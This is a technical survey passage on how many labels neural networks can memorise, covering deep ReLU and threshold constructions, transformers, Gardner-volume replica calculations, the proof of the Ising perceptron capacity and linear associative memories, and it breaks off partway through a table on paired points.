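A year later, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir reduced the number of parameters to √N, up to logarithmic factors, in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*. Their network is 12 units wide and about √N layers deep.

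### Threshold networks save units, not weights

Threshold networks do not allow the same saving, because storing N labels takes at least about N/log N weights at any depth. Depth can still reduce the number of units. Baum asked in 1988 whether about √N units could be enough, and the question stayed open for three decades. It was hard because a threshold unit outputs only the sign of its weighted sum, so later layers can use only which side of each first-layer hyperplane a point is on.

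Vershynin gave an almost complete answer by showing that a deep network of threshold units, ReLUs or a mixture can store N points if it has at least order N log⁵ N connections, not counting those into the first two hidden layers. The result holds for any depth, provided no layer is extremely narrow. The factor log⁵ N is about 500,000 for a million points, so the theorem describes how capacity grows but is of little use for sizing a real network.

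The first hidden layers in this proof have random weights and high thresholds, so each unit responds to few points. Sparse activity patterns overlap very little, so even neighbouring points have nearly perpendicular patterns. One unit can store about as many nearly perpendicular points as it has inputs, so a layer of r units can divide the points into r batches and store one batch per unit.

The points must lie on a sphere and be well separated, and for a smallest distance δ the number of units includes a term of e^(1/δ²). Rajput, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks*, replaced this term with about 1/δ. For δ = 0.1 it falls from roughly 10^43 to 10. Up to logarithmic factors, their network has 1/δ + √N units and n/δ + N weights, and it works in four stages:

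1. The first layer consists of random hyperplanes through the origin. Such a hyperplane passes between two points with probability δ/π if the angle between them is δ. Take 1,000 points, each at least 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) from every other. They form 499,500 pairs, and with 406 random hyperplanes the expected number of pairs that none of them separates is below 1. Some choice of 406 hyperplanes therefore separates every pair and gives each point its own pattern of 0s and 1s.
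2. The next layers compress each pattern to about log N digits.
3. Two further layers expand the patterns again, to about √N digits up to logarithmic factors, in such a way that the patterns fall into linearly independent groups of about √N.
4. About √N units each store the labels of one group, and the output unit adds their results.

Only the first layer needs real-valued weights; the other layers use integers of order at most log N. Rajput and colleagues also show that some sets of points require at least about 1/√δ units in the first layer, which leaves a gap between this lower bound and the upper bound of about 1/δ.

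### A line, a block and a digit

A ReLU outputs a positive input unchanged, so a ReLU network can store a string of labels as the digits of one large number and extract them later. This is called bit extraction. Bartlett and colleagues used it to shatter one conveniently chosen set of points. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir extended it to every well-separated set by also storing the positions of the points.

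**Project the points to a line.** A single unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs. For any N points, some direction shrinks no distance by more than a factor of order N²√n. After rescaling, neighbouring points on the line are at least 2 apart, so their whole-number parts all differ. For points in the unit ball, the positions run from 0 to at most

R = 10N²√(πn)/δ,

so a position rounded down to a whole number takes about log₂ R binary digits. This is the only place where the distance δ matters, and it enters through its logarithm.

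The construction sorts the points by position and groups neighbours into blocks. For each block, the digits of a large number u list the positions of its points, and the digits of another, w, list their labels. A few ReLUs per block compute a function that is 1 on that block's stretch of the line and 0 on all the others. The network multiplies this function by u and by w and adds the results to running totals, so after the last block the totals equal the u and w of the block containing the input. Each block takes about three layers.

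**Read the label.** The network extracts the first position from u and the first label from w, and compares the position with the input's. It adds the label to its output only if the positions match. It then moves on to the next position and label.

In an example with N = 16 points, positions below 64 and labels of 0 or 1, each position takes six binary digits, and the points form four blocks of four.

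| Block | Positions | Digits of u | Digits of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 6, 10, 13 | 000011 000110 001010 001101 | 1001 |
| 2 | 17, 20, 22, 27 | 010001 010100 010110 011011 | 1011 |
| 3 | 31, 35, 38, 41 | 011111 100011 100110 101001 | 0110 |
| 4 | 45, 50, 54, 60 | 101101 110010 110110 111100 | 0010 |

Suppose an input lands at 22.4 on the line. That is in the second block, so the network picks up u = 4,539,803 and w = 11, which are the second row's digits read as binary numbers. The network reads u six binary digits at a time. The first two groups give 17 and 20, which do not match 22.4. The third gives 22, which matches, so the network adds the third binary digit of w, which is 1. It cannot stop early, so it also checks the fourth group, 27, and adds 0. The output is 1.

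ReLUs can read a binary digit using the triangle function, which sends a number z between 0 and 1 to 2z if z is at most 1/2, and to 2 − 2z otherwise. Three ReLUs in two layers compute it. Applying the function i times gives a zigzag that rises wherever the i-th binary digit of z is 0 and falls wherever it is 1. The network therefore applies the function i times to two points that are very close together. If the left-hand point ends up higher, the zigzag is falling and the digit is 1.

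For w = 11, written as the fraction 11/16, the two points are 11/16 + 1/64 = 0.703125 and 11/16 + 1/32 = 0.71875.

| Folds | Left point | Right point | Zigzag | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59375 | 0.5625 | falling | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8125 | 0.875 | rising | 0 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.25 | falling | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | falling | 1 |

The digits are 1011, as they should be.

Using more blocks requires more layers to find the right block, while using fewer, larger blocks requires more layers to read it. With about √N blocks of about √N points, both steps take about √N layers.

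For small N, the construction is much larger than necessary. The general recipe uses 98 layers for the 16 points above, although 15 threshold units in one layer would do. For a million points in the unit ball in 100 dimensions, at least 1/1,000 apart, the recipe needs about 46,000 layers. With 12 units per layer and every connection counted, the network has about 7 million weights, or about seven per label. At 100 million points the total is about 79 million, which is less than one weight per label. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir preferred a simple proof to small constants, and they suspect that a width of 3 would be enough.

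### The same N bits in fewer weights

Each of the 2^N labellings needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must have at least N bits in total. Using only √N weights doesn't lower this minimum, so each must have at least √N bits on average. For a million labels, that means 1,000 weights of 1,000 bits each, whereas computers usually store a weight in 32 bits or fewer.

The network stores more than N bits. In the example, the four values of w hold 16 label digits, and the four values of u hold another 96 digits of positions. In MacKay's picture of storage, the receiver already has the list of points, but the network receives one input at a time and can match it to its label only by comparing it with stored positions. For large N, storing these positions adds about log N bits per label.

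Deep threshold networks also need about N bits in total, up to logarithmic factors, but they use about N weights of a few bits each.

If every weight has B bits, storing N labels takes at least N/B weights, however deep the network is. At 16 bits per weight, a million labels need at least 62,500 weights. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir prove that about N/B weights are also enough, up to logarithmic factors, for any B up to √N. They divide the points into N/B² groups of B² points, use the √N construction to build a small network for each group, and make each network output 0 for points outside its group.

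Placing the small networks side by side gives a wide, shallow network, and placing them one after another gives a narrow, deep one. Up to constants and logarithms, the options for a million labels are as follows.

| Bits per weight | Weights | Total bits | Layers, side by side | Layers, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 | 10,000 |
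| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |

More than √N bits per weight do not help, because the VC dimension bound requires about √N weights even if their precision is unlimited.

Relying on high precision also makes the network fragile. Each fold doubles any error in the number it acts on, so 1,000 folds multiply a rounding error by 2^1,000. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but a network with ordinary arithmetic could not use them.

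### Trading width for depth

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir also found networks of any chosen depth, but these can be very wide. Their network for storing a million labels in about 10 layers is about 10,000 units wide, with most connections set to zero. In *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, Yang and Yang reduce the width to about 100 and use all the connections.

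Their result covers N points in the unit ball, at least δ apart, with labels from a set of C possible values. In this formula only, W stands for the width of the widest hidden layer and L for the number of hidden layers. For a fixed number of inputs, a ReLU network can store every such dataset if W²L² log W reaches the order of

N × (log(1/δ) + log C).

Log(1/δ) is roughly the number of digits needed to write down a position, and log C is the number needed for a label. If δ shrinks no faster than a power of 1/N and C is fixed, then W × L has to be about √N, up to logarithmic factors. A fully connected network has about W²L weights, so the number of weights is about N/L. Doubling the depth halves both the width and the number of weights.

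Yang and Yang get this trade by having the network read several stored points at once. A narrow network reads one position and label after another. Reading γ of them in parallel takes a width of about 2^γ, because each extra digit read in the same number of layers doubles the number of linear pieces needed, but it reduces the depth by a factor of about 2^γ√γ. The extra factor of √γ accounts for the log W in the formula.

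They also prove a lower limit. If networks of width W and depth L can store every such dataset, then W²L² is at least of the order of the larger of these two quantities:

- N log C / (log N + log C)
- the smaller of N and log²(1/δ).

The first quantity comes from the number of labellings. When the number of possible labels grows like a power of N, this quantity is of order N, and the construction matches that order if δ also shrinks like a power of 1/N and the network is wide enough. With only two labels, it is of order N/log N, which leaves a logarithmic gap to the construction. The second quantity comes from the spacing and dominates only when δ is around e^(−√N) or less.

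When log(1/δ) is of order N, another of their bounds shows that a network needs about one parameter per point, which agrees with Siegel's theorem. Siegel left open how many parameters are needed between the two extremes. The new bounds narrow the range of possible growth rates but don't determine the exact one. For example, if log(1/δ) is N^(3/4), the number of parameters needed is between about N^(3/4) and N^(7/8).

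All these results require the labels to come from a finite set. If each label can be any real number in an interval, a network needs at least N parameters to fit them exactly, however far apart the points are. This is because the possible lists of N labels fill an N-dimensional region, which the outputs of a network with fewer than N parameters cannot cover. Approximating the labels can take fewer parameters, because a label with an error of at most ε needs only about log(1/ε) digits.

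### Labels that hold in a ball around each point

The networks above give the right label at the stored points, but a small change in the input can change the output. Reed and Marks raised the same objection to the thin slabs in Baum's construction. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, calculated how many parameters a network needs to prevent this by giving each stored point's label everywhere in a ball around it.

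The radius of the balls must be smaller than ε, half the smallest distance between two points with different labels. At radius ε, the balls around the closest such pair touch, so no continuous function can label both balls correctly. Kim and colleagues therefore write the radius as ρε, with ρ between 0 and 1.

The table gives their bounds for 10,000 points with 100 inputs, without constants and logarithmic factors.

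| Radius as a fraction ρ | Parameters that are enough | Parameters that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.000002 | order 100 | order 100 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 6 million | 2,700 |
| close to 1 | 100 million | 11,000 |

For tiny balls, √N parameters are still enough, so robustness requires almost no extra parameters. However, ρ must be below 1/(5N√n), which is a strict condition. The projection to a line can bring distant points close together but keeps each ball's full width, so the intervals for different points overlap unless the balls are very small.

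The network must keep more directions of the input space when the balls are larger. Kim and colleagues construct a dataset for which the first hidden layer must have at least ρ² × min(N − 1, n) units. With 100 inputs and ρ = 0.5, that is 25 units, while the √N construction starts with one. For balls of ordinary size, the last two columns are still far apart. When ρ is close to 1, the true number of parameters in this example could be anywhere from about ten thousand to a hundred million.

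### Transformers

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as vectors. It has two kinds of layers. A self-attention layer adds to each token's vector a weighted average of information from the other tokens. A feed-forward layer then applies the same small ReLU network to each token separately.

Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that a transformer can store one label for each of N sequences, as in next-token prediction, with about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors. This number hardly depends on the length of the sequences. As in the other results, distinct token vectors must be at least some distance δ apart, and each weight needs about √N bits.

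Their transformer has a single self-attention layer, which does nothing more than take an average:

1. A feed-forward network turns each token into one number.
2. The attention layer averages these numbers over the sequence. The average serves as an identification number for the sequence.
3. A second feed-forward network uses the identification number and the last token to look up the label by bit extraction.

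It is hard to keep the first network small while giving each sequence a different identification number. Kajitsuka and Sato show that counting the occurrences of at most N particular tokens is enough to tell N sequences apart, so the first network can give every other token the value 0. An average ignores token order, so two sequences with the same tokens in a different order must have the same label if they end in the same token.

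A plain feed-forward network that takes a whole sequence as input needs at least one weight per input number. For 100 tokens of 1,000 numbers each, that is 100,000 weights, however few labels the network stores. A transformer needs fewer because it applies the same weights to every token.

The matching lower limit comes from sequences that repeat one token. Averaging such a sequence gives back that token's vector, so the transformer behaves like an ordinary feed-forward network and, by the VC dimension bound, needs about √N parameters.

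If every token in every sequence has its own label, there are nN labels, where n is now the sequence length, and about √(nN) parameters are enough. A million sequences of 100 tokens then take on the order of 10,000 parameters instead of 1,000. Kajitsuka and Sato proved that this many parameters are necessary, but only for a simplified attention that uses only the highest-scoring token. Whether the smooth weighting in real transformers allows fewer is an open problem.

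The √N count also leaves out the embedding table, which holds one vector for each vocabulary item. In the training experiments in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026), this table grows with the number of stored facts.

Transformers also lose this saving when their weights have fixed precision. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025) proved in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* that about N parameters are enough, and that some datasets require that many, if the number of different symbols is fixed and the sequences are short compared with N. This holds both for transformers that answer at once and for those that use a chain of thought, writing out intermediate symbols and adding them to their input before answering.

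A counting argument explains why extra chain-of-thought steps do not help here. With T possible symbols, N sentences can be labelled in T^N ways. The number of settings of P weights with q digits each grows exponentially with P × q. Each setting gives one final answer per sentence, however many steps the transformer takes, so it produces only one labelling. Producing every labelling therefore requires at least about N ln T / q weights.

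Sentence length also matters at fixed precision, unlike in Kajitsuka and Sato's result. Yu and colleagues show that for a transformer of any given size, there are sets of at most ten very long sentences that it cannot store.

A chain of thought changes which datasets a transformer can store. Yu and colleagues show this for transformers that receive no information about token positions, using a task in which a sentence's label depends only on its length. If each sentence repeats a single symbol, a transformer can store the labels only with a chain of thought, because without one, averaging gives the same result for every length. If the sentences contain at least two different symbols, a transformer can store the labels without a chain of thought but not with one. The first intermediate symbol turns the sentence into another sentence in the dataset, one symbol longer and with a different label,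 so the transformer gives both the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. Information about token positions is enough to remove the first limitation, and a spare symbol that never occurs in the stored sentences is enough to remove the second.

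## Random points and the volume of weights that fit them

The constructions for deep networks show how capacity grows with the number of parameters, but their constants are far too large to give the capacity of a particular network. For random points, physicists have calculated the constants. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner fixed a set of random points with random labels and asked what fraction of all weight settings gives every point its label. The capacity is the load, measured in points per weight, at which this fraction vanishes. For a single threshold unit that load is two, which Cover had already found by counting. Unlike Cover's count, Gardner's method can also handle labels that must hold by a margin, weights limited to two values, and typical random points in networks with hidden units.

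### The surviving fraction of weight space

If a unit's threshold is zero, multiplying all its weights by the same positive number does not change its outputs, so we can fix the length of the weight vector. The possible weight vectors then form the surface of a sphere in n dimensions. Each labelled point rules out the half of the sphere where the unit gets that point wrong. The Gardner volume is the fraction of the sphere that remains after N = αn points.

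The 2^N labellings of N points divide the sphere of weights among them, so the fraction that fits a random labelling averages 2^−N. This average is misleading because a few labellings with unusually large regions account for most of it. It stays positive even above a load of 2 points per weight, where almost no labelling has any region. With n weights and 0.847n points, the average fraction is 2^(−0.847n), but the typical fraction is about 2^(−n), which is roughly 40,000 times smaller when n = 100.

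The average of the logarithm of the volume gives the volume's typical size, because the logarithm keeps a few huge values from dominating. This average is much harder to calculate than the average volume, and physicists use the replica method for it.

### What the replica calculation does

The method starts from an identity for the volume V:

average of ln V = limit, as s goes to 0, of (ln of the average of V^s) / s.

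When s is a whole number, V^s is the probability that s independently chosen weight settings, called replicas, all fit the same points. Averaging over the random points leaves an expression that depends only on the overlap q between each pair of replicas, which is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for identical ones. When n is large, one pattern of overlaps dominates the average.

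The calculation then treats s as a continuous number and lets it shrink to 0. *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Nishiyama and Ohzeki, 2024) extends the formula from whole-number s to s near 0 and exchanges the order of the limits in s and n, both without mathematical justification.

The method also requires a guess about the pattern of overlaps. The simplest guess, replica symmetry, is that every pair of replicas has the same overlap. This amounts to assuming that typical solutions (weight settings that fit all the points) form one connected cluster. If solutions fall into separate clusters, pairs within a cluster overlap more than pairs from different clusters, which is called replica symmetry breaking (RSB). One-step RSB allows two values of the overlap, and full RSB allows a continuous range, for clusters within clusters.

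For a single threshold unit with real-valued weights, replica symmetry gives the typical value of (ln V)/n as the minimum over q of

α × E[ln H(u√(q/(1−q)))] + q/(2(1−q)) + ln(1−q)/2.

Here H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, and E is the average over a standard normal u. As q approaches 1, the expression behaves like (1/2 − α/4)/(1−q). If the load α is below 2, it rises to infinity, so the minimum lies at some q below 1 and the volume is positive. If α is above 2, it falls to minus infinity and no volume is left.

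### Labels that hold by a margin

A unit may have to do more than put each point on the correct side. With a margin κ, the weighted sum must exceed zero by at least κ in the direction of the label. The scale is such that a random weight vector gives a random point a weighted sum with a standard deviation of 1. The same calculation then gives a capacity of

α(κ) = 1 / ∫ (t + κ)² φ(t) dt, with t running from −κ to infinity,

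where φ is the standard normal density.

The integral is the average squared amount by which a point's sum falls short of κ when the weights are chosen independently of the points. These sums are normally distributed around zero, so most of them fall short of a positive κ. According to the formula, the unit reaches capacity when the squared shortfalls of all N points add up to n, the number of weights. With no margin, half of the points have no shortfall and the average squared shortfall over all points is 1/2, so the unit can store 2n points.

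| Margin κ | Average squared shortfall | Points per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.92 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 4.99 | 0.20 |

For a single unit with real-valued weights, these results are now theorems. Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved the volume formula in the early 2000s, and Altschuler and Tikhomirov (2024), in *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron*, state it for the case without a margin. The capacity formula holds for every margin κ ≥ 0, as Huang (2024) recounts in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*. (The Ising perceptron is a threshold unit whose weights are all 1 or −1.)

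The proofs rely on convexity. If two weight vectors satisfy all the constraints, so does any mixture of them. The mixture is shorter than the fixed length, but stretching it back to that length only increases its weighted sums. The argument fails when κ is negative, so that points may lie slightly on the wrong side, because stretching then makes a negative sum more negative and can break a constraint. The solutions no longer form a convex set, and the formula is no longer exact. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2025), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, calculate the capacity for negative margins with full replica symmetry breaking (RSB).

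### Weights of 1 and −1

If each of the n weights is 1 or −1, there are 2^n settings. Each setting gives a random point the correct label with probability 1/2, so the expected number of settings that fit N points is 2^(n−N). If N exceeds n by a fixed percentage, this number approaches zero as n grows, so the capacity is at most 1 label per weight.

The volume formula for real-valued weights improves this limit. Krauth and Mézard outlined the argument in 1989, and Altschuler and Tikhomirov wrote out the proof:

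1. Rotate all 2^n settings together by a random rotation. Random points have no preferred direction, so the expected number of settings that fit them stays the same.
2. Each rotated setting is a uniformly random position on the sphere. Its chance of fitting a given set of points is therefore exactly the Gardner volume for real-valued weights.
3. The expected number of solutions for typical points is 2^n times that volume, which is below 1 when (ln V)/n is less than −ln 2, or −0.6931.
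4. The volume formula is a minimum over q, so any choice of q gives an upper limit. At q = 1/2 the average of ln H(u) is exactly −1, and the limit is −α + 0.1534. At α = 0.847 this is −0.6936.

The capacity is therefore at most 0.847.

Krauth and Mézard also predicted the exact value. Under replica symmetry, the logarithm of the typical number of solutions, divided by n, is

E[ln(2 cosh(u√ψ))] + α × E[ln H(u√(q/(1−q)))] − ψ(1−q)/2,

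where ψ is a second parameter, and both q and ψ take the values at which the expression is stationary. Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026) derive this formula in *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron* by working out the effect of adding one weight or one point to a large system. The expression reaches zero at α ≈ 0.833, and beyond that there are typically no solutions.

At that load the overlap q is about 0.564, so two typical solutions agree on 78% of their weights. With real-valued weights, the set of solutions instead shrinks towards a single direction, and q reaches 1 at capacity. Applying the q = 1 criterion to weights of 1 and −1 would give a capacity of 4/π ≈ 1.27, above the maximum possible value of 1.

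### The proof of 0.833

The prediction took 37 years to prove. The proof was difficult because the average number of solutions is again misleading. The solutions for a given set of points lean in a common direction, which varies from set to set. Rare sets whose solutions lean strongly have so many solutions that they dominate the average. Between loads of 0.833 and 1, the average is exponentially large, although a typical set of points has no solutions. In 1998 Kim and Roche proved that the capacity is at most 0.9963.

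Ding and Sun proved the lower bound in a 2019 conference paper and its journal version, Ding and Sun (2025). They estimate the lean with an iterative algorithm called approximate message passing, then count only the solutions that have a prescribed relation to the estimate. The lower bound remains valid because leaving out the other solutions can only reduce the count. The average of the square of this restricted count is comparable to the square of its average, which proves that solutions exist with positive probability at every load below 0.833. Xu, and later Nakajima and Sun, showed that the transition is sharp, which raises this probability to nearly 1.

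An upper bound has to rule out every solution, so a restricted count is not enough. Huang instead chose the lean first and drew random points consistent with it. Huang then proved that any event with a sufficiently small probability in this artificial model is also unlikely in the original one. Because the lean is fixed in the artificial model, the average number of solutions is no longer misleading, and calculating it reduces to maximising a function of two variables.

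Each proof assumed a condition on an explicit function that nobody had proved. Ding and Sun's theorem required a function of one variable to be negative except at two points, and Huang's required a function of two variables never to be positive. Ordinary computer calculations supported both conditions but did not control rounding errors.

Shmalo proved both conditions in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (July 2026) using interval arithmetic, in which the computer replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain it. Huang's condition was harder because it concerns an infinite plane, on which the function approaches zero far from the centre, and because the function is exactly zero at its maximum, where no range of values can settle the sign. A change of coordinates compresses the plane into a bounded region, and the computer showed that the function is negative on each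 of 3,321 cells covering most of that region. Around the maximum, Shmalo proved that an upper bound on the function curves downward along every ray from that point.

The capacity has therefore been proved, and its value lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. The result holds for normally distributed inputs and for the inputs of 1 and −1 that Krauth and Mézard studied.

Shmalo credits two AI systems with most of the work. Anthropic's Fable 5 developed the main mathematical steps, including the change of coordinates, and wrote most of the code and the first draft. OpenAI's Codex re-audited the proof, repaired parts of the code and completed the final runs. Shmalo set the goal, supervised the runs and reviewed the mathematics. Cross-checks caught a wrong error term and a reversed sign, which interval arithmetic could not have found because it guarantees the arithmetic but not the formulas.

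### How many solutions there are, and how far apart

Below capacity, Krauth and Mézard's expression also predicts the number of solutions. Talagrand proved this prediction for small loads, and Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues treat more general constraints in *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities*. In September 2026 OpenAI published a formula for softened versions of the problem, in which a badly classified point makes a setting of the weights count for less in the total instead of excluding it. The formula allows for any degree of replica symmetry breaking, and Franchini and colleagues reach the same formula by their own derivation.

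Physicists also predicted that the solutions are isolated from one another, and Gong and Li (2026) proved this in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*. At every positive load there is a fraction δ such that almost every solution differs from every other solution in the signs of more than δn weights.

Reversing one weight changes the weighted sum of every point by a small amount. Of the αn points, about √n lie so close to the boundary that the change may well put them on the wrong side. The chance that all of them stay on the right side is about e^(−c√n) for some constant c. For k reversed weights the chance is about e^(−c√(nk)), which remains small even when multiplied by the number of ways to choose the k weights, as long as k is a small enough fraction of n.

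With real-valued weights, one can move gradually from any solution to any other. No such path connects isolated solutions, and the known search algorithms do fall short of 0.833.

### Committee machines

A committee machine is a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights. In the simplest version, each of h threshold units outputs one of the two labels, and the network outputs the majority label. In a tree committee, each hidden unit has its own n/h inputs, so there are n adjustable weights. In a fully connected committee, each hidden unit receives all n inputs, so there are nh adjustable weights. The capacities below are in labels per adjustable weight, for large n and typical random points.

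Stojnic (2023) proved upper limits on the capacity of tree committees of threshold units in *Capacity of the treelike sign perceptrons neural networks with one hidden layer*. An older limit comes from multiplying the Cover counts of the hidden units.

| Hidden threshold units | Stojnic's limit | Limit from counting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.025 | 5.421 |
| 5 | 5.769 | 6.425 |

Stojnic's numbers equal the replica-symmetric predictions, so the proof shows that the physicists' simplest answer is a valid upper limit on the capacity. For wide layers it cannot be the capacity itself, because it eventually exceeds the counting limit, which grows only like log h.

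The solutions for one threshold unit form a single cluster, because any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. This does not hold for a committee, where two solutions can classify a point correctly through different units, and their weighted average may misclassify it. The solutions then break up into several clusters, and a calculation that assumes a single cluster overestimates the capacity.

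In fully connected committees, the solutions split into separate clusters partly because the hidden units are interchangeable, so swapping two of them turns any solution into another. Nishiyama and Ohzeki calculate that, for ReLU units, the swapped solution lies in the same cluster as the original up to 0.897 labels per weight and in a different cluster above that.

Allowing for clusters lowers the predicted capacity of wide layers of threshold units to about √(log h) labels per weight, for both kinds of committee. The capacity per weight still increases without limit as the layer gets wider. For ReLUs and other continuous units, it stays finite.

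A simple formula explains the difference. For a very wide tree committee whose hidden units compute a function g, replica symmetry gives a capacity of

2 × (average squared slope of g) / (variance of g),

where the input to g is a standard normal number. The slope appears because the capacity depends on how much a unit's output can change when its weights move slightly. A ReLU has slope 1 for half of its inputs and 0 for the rest, so the average squared slope is 1/2, and the capacity is 2π/(π − 1), or about 2.934. A threshold unit jumps from one output to the other, so a tiny change in the weights can completely reverse its output for points near the boundary. The average squared slope is infinite, and so is the predicted capacity.

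If g is linear, the formula gives 2. *Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis* (Stojnic, 2024) shows that a tree committee of linear units has a capacity of 2 at any width. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the whole network acts as a single threshold unit with n inputs. The nh weights of a fully connected committee therefore store only 2n labels, or 2/h per weight.

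For ReLUs, replica symmetry fails above a load of 1.721, and the true capacity is below 2.934. Annesi and colleagues calculated it with full RSB, using 100 steps to approximate the continuous range of overlaps. They measured how quickly the logarithm of the volume falls as the margin rises. This rate becomes infinite at capacity, so they could extrapolate to the load where that happens. Their values for tree committees of unlimited width are as follows. (Tanh and erf are S-shaped functions, and swish is a smooth relative of the ReLU.)

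| Hidden units | Replica symmetry | One-step RSB | Full RSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 |
| Swish | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |
| Erf | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| Tanh | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |

The replica-symmetric calculation overestimates the ReLU capacity by 11%, while one-step replica symmetry breaking is within 1% of the full result in all four cases. These are physicists' calculations rather than theorems, and the extrapolation relies on an unproved scaling law.

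A wider layer can have a lower capacity per weight. Stojnic's upper limits for tree committees of quadratic units, which square their weighted sum, fall from 4.065 with two hidden units to 3.657 with four, and then level off. The limits for ReLU committees follow the same pattern and are highest at two hidden units.

Fully connected committees store more per weight. Nishiyama and Ohzeki's one-step RSB capacities for very wide layers are 3.812 for ReLUs, 4.186 for erf units and 3.375 for quadratic units. The weights from the same input to different hidden units are negatively correlated, which suggests that different units fit different points. This correlation also cancels the linear part of the units' outputs, which could store only 2n labels regardless of the number of units. Quadratic units have no linear part, and their replica-symmetric capacity is 4 in both kinds of committee.

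### Linear maps that pick one of many outputs

All the capacities so far are for binary labels. In a linear associative memory, a d × d matrix W has to match each of p input vectors with its own target vector. The score of a target u for an input v is uᵀWv, and the memory retrieves an association correctly if the input's own target scores higher than the other p − 1 targets. Researchers study this as a minimal model of how language models recall facts, such as which country a city is in.

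For random vectors, the largest number of associations satisfies

p ln p / d² = 1/2.

Gardner's margin formula explains the result. If a matrix is unrelated to the data, its scores are roughly normal with the same standard deviation, and the largest of p such scores is about √(2 ln p) standard deviations above the mean. Each input's own target therefore needs a margin of κ = √(2 ln p). For large κ, the average squared shortfall from this margin is close to κ² = 2 ln p. With d² weights, the squared shortfalls can total at most d², so the network reaches capacity when 2p ln p = d².

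This is hard to prove because the same p target vectors compete for every input, which makes the constraints strongly correlated. In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) introduced a decoupled version, in which each input has its own independent list of competing targets. They found the value 1/2 with a Gardner-type calculation and later proved it for the decoupled version. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that the original problem has the same threshold.

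For vectors with 1,000 coordinates, the matrix has a million weights and the formula gives about 46,500 associations. The formula is accurate only for extremely large d, and trained networks of moderate size store more than it predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that the required number of weights is closer to 2p ln p − 3p ln(ln p), which would allow about 67,000 associations in this example. Naming one of p targets takes log₂ p bits, so in the limit of large d the memory stores about 0.72 bits per weight, compared with 2 for a single threshold unit.

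The correlation matrix memory, a much older method, adds up the products of each target with its input. Barnfield and colleagues show that it works if d² exceeds 8p ln p, which is four times as many weights as the best matrix needs. The method's correct scores vary widely, so the lowest of them has to exceed the highest competing score. The best matrix raises each correct score just above the competing scores.

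Giorlandino and colleagues also studied matrices of limited rank, which correspond to a linear network with a narrow hidden layer. The capacity p ln p / d² falls from 0.50 at full rank to 0.46 at half rank and 0.31 at quarter rank. They proved these values for the decoupled version. For the original problem, they proved only that the capacity is at least this large.

The logarithm arises because the correct target must score higher than every competitor. Barnfield and colleagues also analysed a weaker requirement, that the target score higher than the average of the highest-scoring fraction r of its competitors. This guarantees that it ranks in the top fraction r. The number of associations per weight is then a constant, given by Gardner's formula with κ equal to the average of the top fraction r of a normal distribution.

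| The target must beat | Margin κ | Associations per weight |
|---|---|---|
| the average of all competitors | 0 | 2 |
| the average of the top 10% | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| the average of the top 1% | 2.67 | 0.12 |
| every competitor | √(2 ln p) | 1/(2 ln p) |

In the two middle rows, the memory can still fail for a fraction of the inputs that shrinks to zero as d grows.

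## Points with structure, and linear readouts of hidden layers

In the counts so far, any point can have any label. The labels of real inputs are more constrained, because two photographs of the same cat nearly always share a label. A capacity computed for arbitrary points therefore underestimates how many photographs a network can store, but overestimates how many cats it can tell apart, because each cat corresponds to many photographs.

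### Pairs that must share a label

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* extends Cover's recursion to points that come in pairs, where both members of a pair must have the same label. As in Cover's proof, every hyperplane passes through the origin of a d-dimensional space, with one dimension per weight. Ψ is the probability that a random hyperplane leaves both members of a pair on the same side. Ψ depends only on the angle between them, falling linearly from 1 at 0° to 0 at 180°.

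Let C₂(N, d) be the number of realisable labellings of N pairs, averaged over all positions of the pairs. Now add a pair with members A and B.

1. Cover's recursion for A alone gives C₂(N, d) + C₂(N, d−1) labellings.
2. Hyperplanes through B realise some of these. Passing through B uses up one dimension, so the number is C₂(N, d−1) + C₂(N, d−2). A tiny tilt gives B either label, so B can always match A.
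3. In the remaining labellings B's label is already determined, and on average it matches A's in a fraction Ψ of them.

Adding up the labellings in which A and B agree gives

C₂(N+1, d) = Ψ × C₂(N, d) + C₂(N, d−1) + (1 − Ψ) × C₂(N, d−2).

In the coin-toss picture, a single point uses up half a weight on average. A pair uses up zero, one or two weights, with probabilities Ψ/2, 1/2 and (1 − Ψ)/2, so the average is 3/2 − Ψ. The unit reaches its capacity when the pairs have used up all d weights, at about

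2d / (3 − 2Ψ) pairs.

| Angle between the members | Pairs per weight | Points per weight |
|---|---|---|
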